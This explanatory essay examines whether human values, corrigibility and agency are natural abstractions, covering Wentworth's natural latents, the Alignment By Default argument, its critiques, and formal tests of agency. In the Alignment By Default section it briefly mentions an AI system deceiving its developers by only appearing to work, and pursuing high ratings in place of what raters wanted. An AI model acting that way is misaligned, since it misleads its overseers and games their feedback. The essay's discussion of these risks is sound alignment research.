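# Are human values, corrigibility and other normative concepts natural abstractions?

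## What makes a concept a natural abstraction

A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that a wide range of learning systems would converge on, because it carries the information that is relevant elsewhere. "Tree" and "temperature" are the usual examples. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want, and its main proponent is John Wentworth, an independent researcher. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said the natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts, which are that many different kinds of mind in our world will arrive at roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the abstractions humans already use, and that they consist mostly of information that stays relevant at a distance. Observation could refute the claim that minds converge. The explanation that they converge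 because of distance is a mathematical proposal, which could fail even if the convergence were real. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, a review of the research, treats the two as separate hypotheses.

Trees are an easy case. Normative concepts, which people use to evaluate or guide, are harder. Examples are good, fair, harmful, obedient and entitled to respect. No instrument measures fairness, and people who agree on every fact of a case still disagree about whether the outcome was fair. Such concepts may nevertheless have the same standing as "tree", or they may be vague, contested and peculiar to human psychology and culture. Deciding between these possibilities requires a test that doesn't depend on how obvious a concept feels to the people who have it. The closest thing to one is a pair of conditions from probability theory.

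### What survives at a distance

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes how the exact position of each molecule in a tree's trunk affects its surroundings, but noise from the air molecules in between wipes out those effects before they reach an observer across a field. The fine pattern of the bark is lost too. A much shorter summary remains, containing the information about the tree that is relevant to distant things, including other trees. For example, a botanist can learn a fair amount about oaks in the next county by studying one oak, without knowing the positions of its molecules.

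A mind with unlimited memory would not need a summary such as "tree", because it could simulate every molecule in the forest and predict everything from that. Brains and neural networks cannot hold that much information, so they have a reason to keep only what helps them predict distant things. According to Wentworth's telephone theorem, in worlds like ours, where things act directly only on their neighbours, the only information that still matters over a long enough distance is information that is almost perfectly conserved along the way.

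### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable is a quantity that we don't observe directly but infer because it explains patterns among our observations. A coin's bias is one example, since we only see heads and tails. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) puts two conditions on such a variable.

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the observations are independent of one another once the latent variable is known. Redundancy means that each observation, or batch of observations, is enough by itself to recover the latent variable. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes such a variable as holding "all and only" the information that the observations share. It holds all of that information because of mediation, and only that information because of redundancy.

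The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container comes very close to meeting both conditions. It is redundant because you can find it by measuring any chunk of the gas that contains a great many molecules. It also mediates between chunks that are some way apart. Once you know the temperature, knowing the positions and velocities of the molecules in one chunk doesn't help you predict those in the other, because collisions have scrambled any finer connection.

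Whether temperature is a natural abstraction depends on which parts of the world are being considered. Chunks of gas must be well apart, because neighbouring chunks affect each other directly. If the gas is in a piston that can expand, heat up or leak, temperature alone no longer mediates between distant chunks, and an observer also needs either the pressure or the density (the ideal gas law gives the third quantity from the other two). Two pistons pushing against each other share a pressure, but their temperatures may differ.

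Nothing outside a textbook meets the conditions exactly, and Wentworth and Lorell therefore attach an error to each. Write X₁ and X₂ for two observations, Λ (lambda) for the latent variable and ε for the permitted error, in bits. Mediation becomes

D_KL( P(X₁, X₂, Λ) ‖ P(Λ) · P(X₁|Λ) · P(X₂|Λ) ) ≤ ε

The left-hand side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. Here it compares the true distribution with the one that would hold if X₁ and X₂ had no link except through Λ. It is zero when mediation is exact. Otherwise it equals the information, in bits, that one observation still carries about the other for someone who already knows Λ. Redundancy becomes

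H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε, for each observation Xᵢ

where H(Λ|Xᵢ) is the residual entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains about the latent variable after one observation or batch. (A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.) Both errors can take any size from zero up, so naturalness comes in degrees, and the mathematics does not fix a point at which a concept stops being natural.

### Two thousand coin flips

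Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias, as far as she knows, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because flips of a coin are independent for anyone who knows its bias. The median is close to redundant, because the same side will come up more often in both batches unless the coin is nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol has real doubt about the first median after seeing the second batch only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. She gives that a probability of about 0.06, and her uncertainty there is roughly one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits. The exact residual entropy is 0.058 bits.

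A theorem in the same paper limits how uncertain someone can be about the median if they know the bias. The limit is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, here 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A more careful derivation lowers it to 0.058 bits.

The median and the bias each fail one of the two conditions for a natural latent. Someone who knows only that heads won, and then learns that the first batch had 900 heads, should expect about 900 in the second, so the median does not mediate. By a normal approximation, the two batches share nearly four bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one of them. The bias to ten decimal places is not redundant, since 1,000 flips cannot determine the tenth digit. Rounding it to about one decimal place is a compromise, because keeping more digits increases the residual entropy and keeping fewer leaves out more of the shared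 information. A blunt moral verdict such as "harmful" might resemble the median, in that different observers could easily recover it but it would miss much of what they care about.

Whether a system has a natural latent can depend on how it is divided into parts. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* considers three flips of a biased coin. Redundancy would require an observer to be able to work out the latent from any single flip. A flip is one bit, so the latent could only be that flip's outcome. But the first flip's outcome does not make the other two independent and cannot be worked out from them, so there is no natural latent. With two batches of 500 flips of the same coin, the bias is approximately a natural latent. For a concept such as kindness, the corresponding choice is between single acts and long stretches of conduct, and whether kindness is a natural abstraction may depend on that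 choice.

### What the conditions guarantee

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but use different latent variables. If Alice's variable is a natural latent over those parts, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of hers. The translation may not work in reverse, because Bob's variable may contain more information. If his variable is a natural latent too, the two contain the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice's variable mediates, and all she knows about Bob is that he agrees with her predictions and that his variable mediates too. She can be sure that her variable is recoverable from his only if hers is also redundant, and therefore a natural latent. This is because Bob might use one of the two parts itself as his variable, and hers would then have to be recoverable from that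 part alone. When the conditions hold approximately, the translation is approximate too.

These assumptions are substantial. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the observations into parts and on the probability of every combination of those parts, and Bob's variable must account for everything that links the parts. Alice and Bob can disagree about the rest of the world. When the observations are moral judgments, they must agree on what judgments to expect, but they can condemn different acts themselves and still predict each other's condemnations equally well.

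The theorem does not ensure that a natural latent exists over the parts, or that any given mind will represent it. Wentworth and Lorell offer an argument for convergence that they present as intuitive. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, which suits a system with little bandwidth. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, which suits a system that must not depend on any single input.

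*Abstractions are not Natural* rejects this and attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities among the systems that converge. Its example is a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. One program earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. If the program has to be short, it will probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". Another program with the same senses and length limit earns points for a white rim and a black centre, so it has no use for those categories. If senses and memory limits also vary, the "wide variety" of minds in the hypothesis begins to look like a set of similar minds.

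Wentworth replied that the environment does have to be mostly the same, but the rest does not. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet came to need both concepts as their abilities grew. He also granted that a lack of convergence among systems with different goals would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis, provided that the systems had acquired fairly general abilities. The pixel game requires no general abilities, so by that standard it is not a counterexample. But by the same standard, agreement about "good" among people with similar bodies, upbringings and aims is weak evidence that the concept is natural, and agreement among capable agents with very different goals would be much stronger.

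### Clusters with fuzzy borders

Borderline cases are a weak objection to a concept, though people often raise them. *Disguised Queries* describes an imaginary factory where a worker sorts blue, furry, egg-shaped objects called "bleggs" from smooth red cubes called "rubes". About 98% of bleggs contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium, as rubes do. If a furry purple egg arrives, the worker can still treat it as a blegg and guess that it contains vanadium, because 95% of purple bleggs do. Even a blegg that contains palladium almost always glows in the dark, as other bleggs do and rubes do not. Deciding whether that object is really a blegg would not change any of these predictions.

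*Neural Categories* depicts the same inference with a network that has a central node for the category and five surrounding nodes for colour, shape, texture, glow and contents. Each feature connects only to the centre, so the category mediates between the features. The network infers the category from shape and texture, then infers the glow and metal contents from the category. Mediation would fail if sea-blue objects never glowed, because colour would then carry information about glow that the category did not.

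According to *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, real kinds have this structure at two levels. One can tell whether a particular animal is a dog from its face, its bark or its genome. One can also learn what dogs are like in general from any thousand dogs picked at random, though not from a single dog, which might have three legs. Borderline cases, such as a whale being near the edge of both "fish" and "mammal", don't undermine either concept.

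So disputed cases at the edge of "fair" or "person" are weak evidence about whether these concepts are natural abstractions. Wentworth named a different warning sign in the AXRP interview, which is that people who use the same word keep getting confused when they talk to each other because no two of them have quite the same concept. He added, with politics in mind, that some words are under social pressure to be bad abstractions.

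Concepts that people invented can also be natural abstractions. Laws could have been different, but where police, courts and citizens mostly agree on what the law is, an alien who studied any large group of them would find the same laws. Sorting its data differently would not change those laws. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* checks this example only for redundancy, not mediation, so the case that laws are natural abstractions is incomplete. But it does answer the objection that a social construct must be an arbitrary way of looking at the facts.

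### Why alignment researchers ask about values

Whether a concept is a natural abstraction matters in practice because it affects how much instruction a learner needs. A one-megabyte image has about 8 million bits, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible ways to sort such images into those with a dog and those without. Singling out one of them from labelled examples alone would take around 2^8,000,000 examples. Children learn the word "dog" from between one and five, presumably because the patterns they have already noticed in the world leave only a few possible meanings for the word.

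If human values are natural in this sense, a system that learns to predict the world may form a usable representation of them, as Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default*, and a modest amount of feedback might be enough to pick it out. Researchers have a similar hope for corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let its principal (the person or group it acts for) correct, change or shut it down, and not to manipulate or obstruct the principal. If neither concept is natural, a system could fit all of a developer's examples and still behave in other cases in ways that no human would call good or obedient.

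## Deciding which claim about values to test

People who say that human values are a natural abstraction may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

- The inputs to values are natural. The things that people care about, such as children, friendship and food, are things that most capable minds would pick out.
- The concept of human values is natural. Most systems that studied people would form much the same representation of what people value, whether or not they shared the values.
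- Minds in general would come to hold human values. Aliens and AI systems would end up caring about what people care about.
- Goodness, in the sense of what people teach and praise, is natural. The lessons that parents, teachers and neighbours hand down form a pattern that any careful observer would find.

Lying could be a natural category even if there were no general pattern in how people value honesty. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A mind that had to predict people would probably separate lies from mistakes, because a liar, unlike someone who is mistaken, acts on a belief that contradicts what he said. Attitudes to lying may be less uniform. One person may refuse to falsify an invoice, willingly tell a dying relative that all is well, and take pride in bluffing at poker. If such attitudes varied independently from person to person, an observer would have a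 clear concept of a lie but would have to learn each person's attitude to each kind of lie separately.

Suppose instead that the attitudes are related closely enough that any good observer would form the same concept of what people value in honesty. A confidence trickster would have that concept, because his work depends on knowing which assurances his victims rely on and how betrayed they will feel. An AI system could likewise have an accurate representation of what people value that had no influence on its own choices. Studying people for longer would improve its predictions but would not give it a reason to care about what they value.

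Suppose every capable agent came to care about honesty, perhaps because agents that trade must rely on each other's word. What people teach as honesty could still be a local mixture of rules. Children learn to tell the truth to a teacher, to thank an aunt for a jumper they dislike, and not to tell tales on their friends. Nobody could work out those rules from the fact that agents care about honesty. Conversely, an alien might discover a town's moral rules as easily as its laws, even if the townspeople privately cared about other things.

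An analogy from the online debate about Wentworth's work separates knowing human values from sharing them. Most civilizations would probably have a concept of a sphere. Few would think of the exact shape of a human body, but any that dealt with humans would soon need a shorthand for it. If human values are like that shape, only minds that deal with humans will represent them. That would be enough for a developer who plans to find the representation inside a trained system and make the system act on it, but it would not help one who hopes that care for others will develop by itself under the right training.

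### From branches to values

*Alignment By Default* asks whether a system might end up pursuing human values if AI development continued as it was going. It begins with an imaginary simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation contains all the information about their values and predicts everything those values lead them to do. But nobody could use it to direct another machine towards those values, because nothing in it identifies which facts about the molecules are the values. Wentworth calls this missing piece the embedding, meaning how the values are represented in the model, and finding it is the hard part.

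A molecular simulation of a forest would likewise contain trees without marking them. Yet neural networks trained only to predict often have a simple embedding of "tree", in which the activity of one neuron, or a direction in the activity of a few, tracks whether a tree is present. Such embeddings appear across a fair variety of network designs and datasets, and Wentworth attributes them to the networks' limited memory.

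Wentworth argues that human values could have a neat summary even if they are a jumble of heuristics that happened to help people's ancestors reproduce. He says a tree is a biological jumble too, yet "tree" is a natural abstraction, and he thinks "human" is another. Because values are a property of humans rather than a separate object, he compares them to a tree's branching pattern. The information in "tree" splits approximately into components, including branching, and he expects the information in "human" to split similarly, with values as one component.

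Much depends on that comparison, and it is the least secure step. People can see how a tree branches, but they have to infer a person's values from conduct, which also depends on what the person believes, fears and is able to do. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. His largest source of doubt was how to treat properties of natural abstractions, the question that the branching comparison bears on.

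The rest of the path concerns the system's aims. Developers train the system further on data about what people want, but this data can only be a proxy. A system that learned exactly how the data was produced could, for example, pursue high ratings instead of what the raters wanted. Wentworth's hope depends on the data being noisy enough to fit human values as well as it fits the rating process. A system that already has a simple embedding of values can then score well by using it, and the values would serve as "a proxy for our proxy". The data must be good enough to lead the system to its representation of values but poor enough to hide how people produced the data, and Wentworth warns that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

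Given a simple embedding, he put the chance that a system would adopt human values as its aim at 10–20%. He saw deception as the main danger, since developers who keep whatever seems to work will also keep systems that only appear to work. Multiplying the probabilities of the two stages gives 7–14%, which agrees with his overall figure of about 10% in the short term (he guessed half that in the long term). Most of his pessimism was therefore about the second stage, in which a system that has the right concept must also adopt it as its aim.

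A later reviewer pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on neural networks. Any system that already has the right concepts can learn values from fewer labelled examples, much as a child learns the word "dog". But it needs some labelled examples, and its designers still need a correct assumption about how the labels relate to the values.

### The narrower claim about inputs

Many readers took the essay to claim that human values themselves are a natural abstraction. In the discussion under *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth replied that he was confident only about the "inputs to human values", the term *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) had already used for the concepts that humans care about. He added that almost everyone he had talked to had missed this. He later said that his 70% estimate was for the inputs and the natural abstraction hypothesis together,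 and that he would now give at least 85%. In October 2022 he said he was agnostic about whether human values are natural, and conceded that the essay had explained the distinction between values and their inputs badly.

The concession is fair, because the essay attaches the 70% to "a simple embedding of human values", which is a claim about the concept rather than its inputs. The move from 70% to 85% is therefore weak evidence that he became more confident in any one claim. Citing the 85% as support for natural human values attributes to him a claim he declined to make.

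However, the claim about inputs solves a puzzle about how values can refer to things in the world. A mother wants her child to be well, and an illusion of a healthy child would not satisfy her, because what she cares about is out in the world. But "child" is her brain's summary of an enormous number of particles, and a different brain might summarize them differently. If most capable minds would make roughly the same summary, they can all identify what she cares about. That alone would not be enough for them to know how much she cares, or what she would give up for it.

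Wentworth has doubts about whether values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they vary between cultures far more than the category "tree" does. He guesses that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural than "human values", but perhaps only in environments that consist mainly of human minds.

One commenter on the 2020 essay doubted that "human values" names a single concept. It might mean what an ideal philosopher would endorse after very long reflection, in which case the commenter could see ten examples and not recognize them. Or it might mean whatever people use the phrase for. A system that learned from human language would pick up that meaning whether or not it was a natural abstraction, as it would with any common phrase, so its fluent use of the phrase is poor evidence that the concept is natural. Fluent use is also no evidence that the concept is a good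 target. People use the phrase in contradictory ways, and the commenter expected that an AI maximizing "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the words would produce a lot of showy virtue and little improvement in the world.

### A goal needs a pattern to refer to

In 2025 Wentworth asked what has to be true of the world before a goal makes sense. His example is a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the flock's pecking order. Hens do form an approximate order. If Ada pecks Bess and Bess pecks Cleo, then Ada usually pecks Cleo and not the reverse. If the flock were full of cycles, with Cleo pecking Ada, no hen would be third and the farmer's goal would not refer to anything. The farmer has to watch the hens to learn which kind of flock he has, because a definition of "third" can't tell him.

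A pecking order only has to be approximate, so it can still exist if there are a few cycles, such as hen A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A. It would also still exist if we had a complete account of each hen's brain, just as temperature still exists when we track individual molecules. If there were no order, the farmer could try to impose one, or he could recall why he wanted the hen to be third and pursue that goal directly.

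"Align AI with human values" is the same sort of goal. Wentworth accepts people's stated preferences and their choices as useful proxies for their values, but he says that human values are neither of these, nor the amount of dopamine people release. The goal therefore requires some other pattern in human minds that "human values" refers to. He proposes a model in which the brain summarizes its reward signals by assigning values to things in the world. If people do not fit that model even approximately, he thinks it probably makes no sense to talk about their values in the way he does.

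This puts a condition on the claim that the concept of human values is natural, because observers cannot converge on a pattern that isn't there. The condition doesn't apply to the claim about inputs, since children and food would be easy to pick out even if people's caring about them followed no pattern. Wentworth also limits the argument to one person's values and deliberately leaves aside how to combine the values of many. Each person could have well-defined values even if humanity as a whole had none, so a developer who wants to align a system with everyone also needs evidence of a pattern across people.

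He adds that people understood pecking orders for centuries before anyone measured them, and would have been foolish to give up the idea for lack of research. That is a reasonable defence of using an untested concept. But a farmer can see that a pecking order contains a cycle when a hen pecks one ranked above her, while someone who relies on an intuitive notion of values has no equally direct way to notice that it has failed.

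### What people want and what people praise

Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) argues that "human values" and "goodness" are different things, although philosophers and AI researchers often treat the terms as interchangeable. He suggests that people can find out what they value by imagining things and noticing how much yearning, or in his word "yumminess", each produces. His own list includes a mathematical theory of how minds work, a great night of dancing and particular dishes at particular restaurants. By goodness he means whatever messages people spread about what other people should value. His examples, which he learned from parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films, include not stealing, sharing with other children, following rules and not picking his nose. Loving connection is a large part of both values and goodness, but each includes other things.

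The messages spread for different reasons. Rules against theft help people trust each other, which makes it easier for everyone to get what they want. People with a strong sense of disgust promote cleanliness to those with a weaker one. Other rules seem designed to make children easier to manage, and some serve political ends. This variety counts against goodness being one natural abstraction. A single summary would mediate between all these messages only if, once an observer knew the summary, learning a community's attitude to theft didn't help them predict its attitude to nose-picking. Because the messages have so many separate causes, an observer might do better with several summaries than with one.

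Wentworth's main example of conflict is a gay man in a society that condemns his attraction to men. Condemnation rarely removes the attraction, and it often adds shame or isolation. Wentworth still advises people to keep the moral rules that their own long-term values require, often because those values involve other people, and to let the rest go. In the essay, an imaginary man named Albert ignores moral rules and ends up shut out of communities that rely on trust, or broke, in prison or ill.

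Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the essay leaves out norms that people have made their own. He described a 12-year-old girl who loves wearing a crop top with giant sweatpants because older teenagers and celebrities do. She rolls her eyes when her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, and she arranges her pillows in a way nobody taught her. Wentworth's contrast covers the lecture on kindness and the pillows, but not her love of the outfit, which she learned from others. Wentworth replied that the style is one of her values if the style itself produces the yearning. If she mostly feels social anxiety or wants people to like her, the style is not one of her values, though being liked may be.

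The reply saves the definition but weakens the contrast between goodness and values. Goodness now depends on where a message comes from, and values depend on what a person feels, so one thing can easily be both. Another commenter compared this to dividing computers into laptops and machines that run Unix. The overlap also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If people in many places say they care about fairness, they may be repeating a lesson, or they may have absorbed it so fully that they now want fairness.

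A commenter who thinks friends should help each other when ill pointed out that shopping for a sick friend is mostly annoying and produces no yearning. Another asked Wentworth to compare the gay man with a heroin addict. Both yearn for something that society condemns, so the essay's two categories don't distinguish them. But the addict is right that he would rather not want heroin, while the gay man who has learned to hate his attraction may be wrong that he would rather not have it. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing which desires a person wants to have, and we can't learn that from yearning or social approval.

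Wei Dai, a longtime writer on the philosophy of AI alignment, raised a harder case. Suppose a sadist takes great pleasure in torturing animals, though everyone has taught him that it is wrong. On Wentworth's account, torture is among the sadist's values and the prohibition is mere goodness, so he should obey it only as far as doing so serves his values in the long run. Dai asked whether Wentworth really held this view. Wentworth answered that the sadist would have practical reasons to refrain, because other people hate to see animals tortured and he probably wants to keep his friends. But Wentworth accepted the principle that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should torture many. He thought people resist this conclusion mostly because they want their own values to be the one true good.

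Dai objected partly to Wentworth's confidence. He considers the nature of morality an unsolved problem, and thought Wentworth was offering a contested answer to readers who would not examine it carefully. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, which Dai wrote partly in response, takes its title from that worry. No test of natural abstraction could settle the dispute. Even if an outside observer could easily learn what the sadist yearns for and what his society forbids, and Wentworth and Dai agreed exactly on both, the two men would still disagree about which should guide him.

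### Several concepts in the same neighbourhood

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, thinks there may be too many natural abstractions for the hypothesis to be much use here. People have several ways of talking about one another, each with its own basic concepts, and they call more than one of those concepts "human values". If none of them is natural, a developer cannot assume that a system shares any of them. If one is, Steiner sees no reason the others would not be natural too. The developer then has to use examples to distinguish the right concept from the others, and the more similar the concepts are, the more carefully the developer must choose those examples.

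The theorem about Alice and Bob limits this objection. If people make the same predictions, their concepts of human values can differ substantially only if the concepts summarize different observations or meet the theorem's conditions loosely. Both seem likely. People's behavior at work, their regrets in old age and their votes are different kinds of evidence, and the best summary of one may not be the best summary of another.

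Steiner also suspects that natural concepts may shade into one another without gaps, while Wentworth expects gaps. In discussing his 2021 project, Wentworth argued that a mind may or may not use the concept "tree", but that there is no natural concept arbitrarily close to "tree" and yet distinct from it. On his view, what a mind cares about affects which of the available concepts it uses, but not which concepts are available. Gaps are plausible for trees, which look very different from most things that aren't trees. It is less clear whether there are gaps between concepts of value, since "what people want", "what they would want if better informed" and "what they are glad to have got" differ by small steps.

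One reply to Steiner is that some abstractions are more natural than others. A system is more likely to use a concept the more strongly efficient learners favour it and the more simply they can represent it, so the existence of many similar but less natural concepts may not matter. But the same reply includes a guess that the most natural concept in this area is a smaller summary underlying the set of values that well-informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue, rather than the set itself. As a reader pointed out, this looks like the original difficulty again, because the system would use a concept similar to the one its developers wanted, but not the same.

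*Take 5*, Steiner's follow-up, adds that learners are lazy, in the sense that once a neural network has found one way to solve a problem, training does little to make it find another, because another wouldn't raise its score. A network might therefore never form the concept its developers had in mind, even if that concept were natural.

John Maxwell, commenting on Wentworth's 2021 project, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. The "unique abstraction" version says there is one natural way to summarize a given part of the world, and that humans and machines will both arrive at it. The "useful abstraction" version says there are several, but few enough that a system that collects many of them will probably have the human one. Maxwell accepted only the second version. Languages, cultures and rival schools within one science categorize the same facts differently, and some ancient cultures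 had no concept of zero. Present-day humans may lack some equally basic concept that a more capable system would have.

Traditional Polynesian navigators are a good test of the distinction. While sailing between two islands, they track the position of a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this third island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had great difficulty with Western charts. Both methods get a boat to its destination, so there was more than one useful way to summarize a voyage. This is still consistent with the claim that the sea and the stars fixed a limited set of workable methods, and that tools and upbringing determined which one a sailor learned.

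Maxwell remained optimistic because a system that forms many concepts of what people value may well form the right one. Its developers would then need a way to check which of its concepts matches their own. He thought this looked feasible, and that a method that worked on many kinds of learning system would be especially valuable.

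## Testing agency, preference and personhood

Any claim about what people value assumes that we can tell which things have values, what they prefer, and which of them are persons. Observers who could not converge on agency, preference or personhood would be unlikely to converge on human values. Each concept needs its own test because a thing can fall under one but not another. For example, a chess program pursues a goal, but hardly anyone thinks it is a person.

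### Agents as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system is an agent if people can predict it well by treating it as one. In this strategy, which he called the intentional stance, the observer ascribes beliefs and desires to the system and expects it to do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. The observer can instead take the physical stance, predicting from the laws of physics and the system's make-up, or the design stance, predicting from what the system is for, as most of us do with an alarm clock. The intentional stance is useless for a falling stone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that anyone who says the stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why it falls in a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly.

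Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, suppose 900 black and white dots form stripes, except for nine dots that are the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes takes few bits, and naming the nine exceptions takes about 10 bits each, or 90 in all. If half the dots were wrong, describing the stripes would save nothing and there would be no pattern. By the same standard, a creature's beliefs and desires are real if ascribing them gives a shorter description of what it does. But Dennett also accepted that two people could compress the same behaviour differently, each tolerating different errors, and that no further fact would make one of them right. His account therefore gives a stronger reason to expect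 observers to agree on which things are agents than on what each agent wants.

Wentworth's account of "basic agency" also relies on compression. A system is a basic agent if the most compact description of it is that it chooses its outputs, given its inputs, to make its surroundings look optimized for a consistent goal. A thermostat qualifies because it runs the heater more on cold days than on mild ones, so the room ends up at the same temperature. A heater that is always on does not qualify, because the room's temperature varies with the weather.

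Another of his examples, from the AXRP interview, is how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar even though its measurements are very noisy at that tiny scale. It keeps swimming if the sugar concentration has been rising, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Bacteria in a tray soon gather around a sugar cube. Biologists talk about what the cell "knows" and "decides", but their models are large systems of chemical equations, and nobody has a general method for extracting a goal from them.

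The two conditions for a natural latent, redundancy and mediation, give a reasonable result here. Suppose we watch many bacteria swim from many starting points and divide the records into large batches. We can learn from any batch that the bacteria head for sugar, so their goal is redundant. Once we know the goal and where the sugar is, we learn little more from one batch about where the bacteria in another will end up, so the goal also mediates between their destinations. It doesn't mediate between their paths, because we could still learn from one batch how often the bacteria in another tumble.

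But "keep swimming while the sugar rises, otherwise tumble" is about as short as "try to reach the sugar". The thermostat, which Dennett called the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance makes sense, is ambiguous in the same way. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a much clearer case. Orseau and colleagues note that a mechanical description of it would be a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

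### Calculating the odds that something is an agent

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and computed the probability that it was an agent rather than a "device". A device's next move depends only on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves, which allows about 10¹⁴ strict rules. An agent wants one of the balloons and takes a shortest route to it, with some rate of error. The observer begins by giving the two families equal odds, and then

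P(agent | moves) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the average probability that the members of a family, weighted by how plausible they were at the start, give to the moves that the triangle made.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, it was almost certainly a device, according to the calculation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 940 to 1. The odds were nearly 100,000 to 1 when it reached the blue balloon, even though it took 66 steps and could have done it in 36. That balloon was hard to reach, so a device would seldom have got there.

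In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards the green one before reaching the first. If the observer assumes that agents never change their goals, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. If the observer assumes that agents occasionally change goals, the odds are about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent. Both calculations use the same moves, so the different results come from the observer's assumptions about agents. Someone who had never seen a person change goals could make the same mistake about people.

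If an observer tries to avoid such assumptions by considering every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight, the distinction between agents and devices largely disappears. A device can contain a general-purpose planner, so redescribing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that planner, and no amount of evidence can push the odds in favor of an agent beyond a fixed limit. Penalizing slow programs restores the distinction, but almost everything may then look like an agent, because agents aren't penalized for the computation their planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest handicapping agents to compensate, though the observer has to choose how large the handicap should be. Like "tree", "agent" is a useful concept for minds with limited computing power.

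### Asking whether a system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A shop that sets its prices to make a profit fits this definition, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become thriftier. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. According to the paper, a test that considers only what a system does may still count the rock as an agent, because the rock is perfectly suited to stopping the water.

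Their main example is a mouse that stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The squares are icy, so the mouse ends up where it chose to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% chance of cheese, and going left gives it 30%. If an experimenter makes the cheese appear on the left 90% of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that learns about the change will start going left. The experimenter can also test whether the mouse cares about its position apart from the cheese. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

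A thermostat fails this test by itself. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that when a system is trained by reward, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. A finished system that could read a notice about the change and act on it would pass. By this reasoning, a bacterium that kept swimming towards a sugar-like chemical it couldn't digest would fail, although bacteria and natural selection together might pass.

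The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the procedure identifies the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. The procedure can also miscount agents. When a person and a robot share a goal, which breaks one of its assumptions, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the model has separate variables for how the ice and the cheese behave, although the models with and without these variables are essentially the same. The paper's measure avoids those extra variables and gives a degree of goal-directedness rather than a yes or no.

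### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system counts as an agent unavoidably depends on the observer's choices. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The observer has to make a choice before applying each of these conditions. The boundary of a person using a stick may or may not include the stick. Whether the person is the source of an action depends on which causal variables are in the model. A broken thermostat stuck at 20° could have 20° as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so the observer needs a rule for excluding such goals. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts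 as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices a reference frame and describe them as arbitrary. They say that their argument is philosophical and that they have not yet defined a frame mathematically or given a proof. Their examples also don't show that the choices are arbitrary. Someone could describe a rock as trying to look like a rock, but that description predicts nothing new, so capable observers may be less likely to choose it. Even temperature depends on a choice of frame, because it depends on how an observer divides up the gas.

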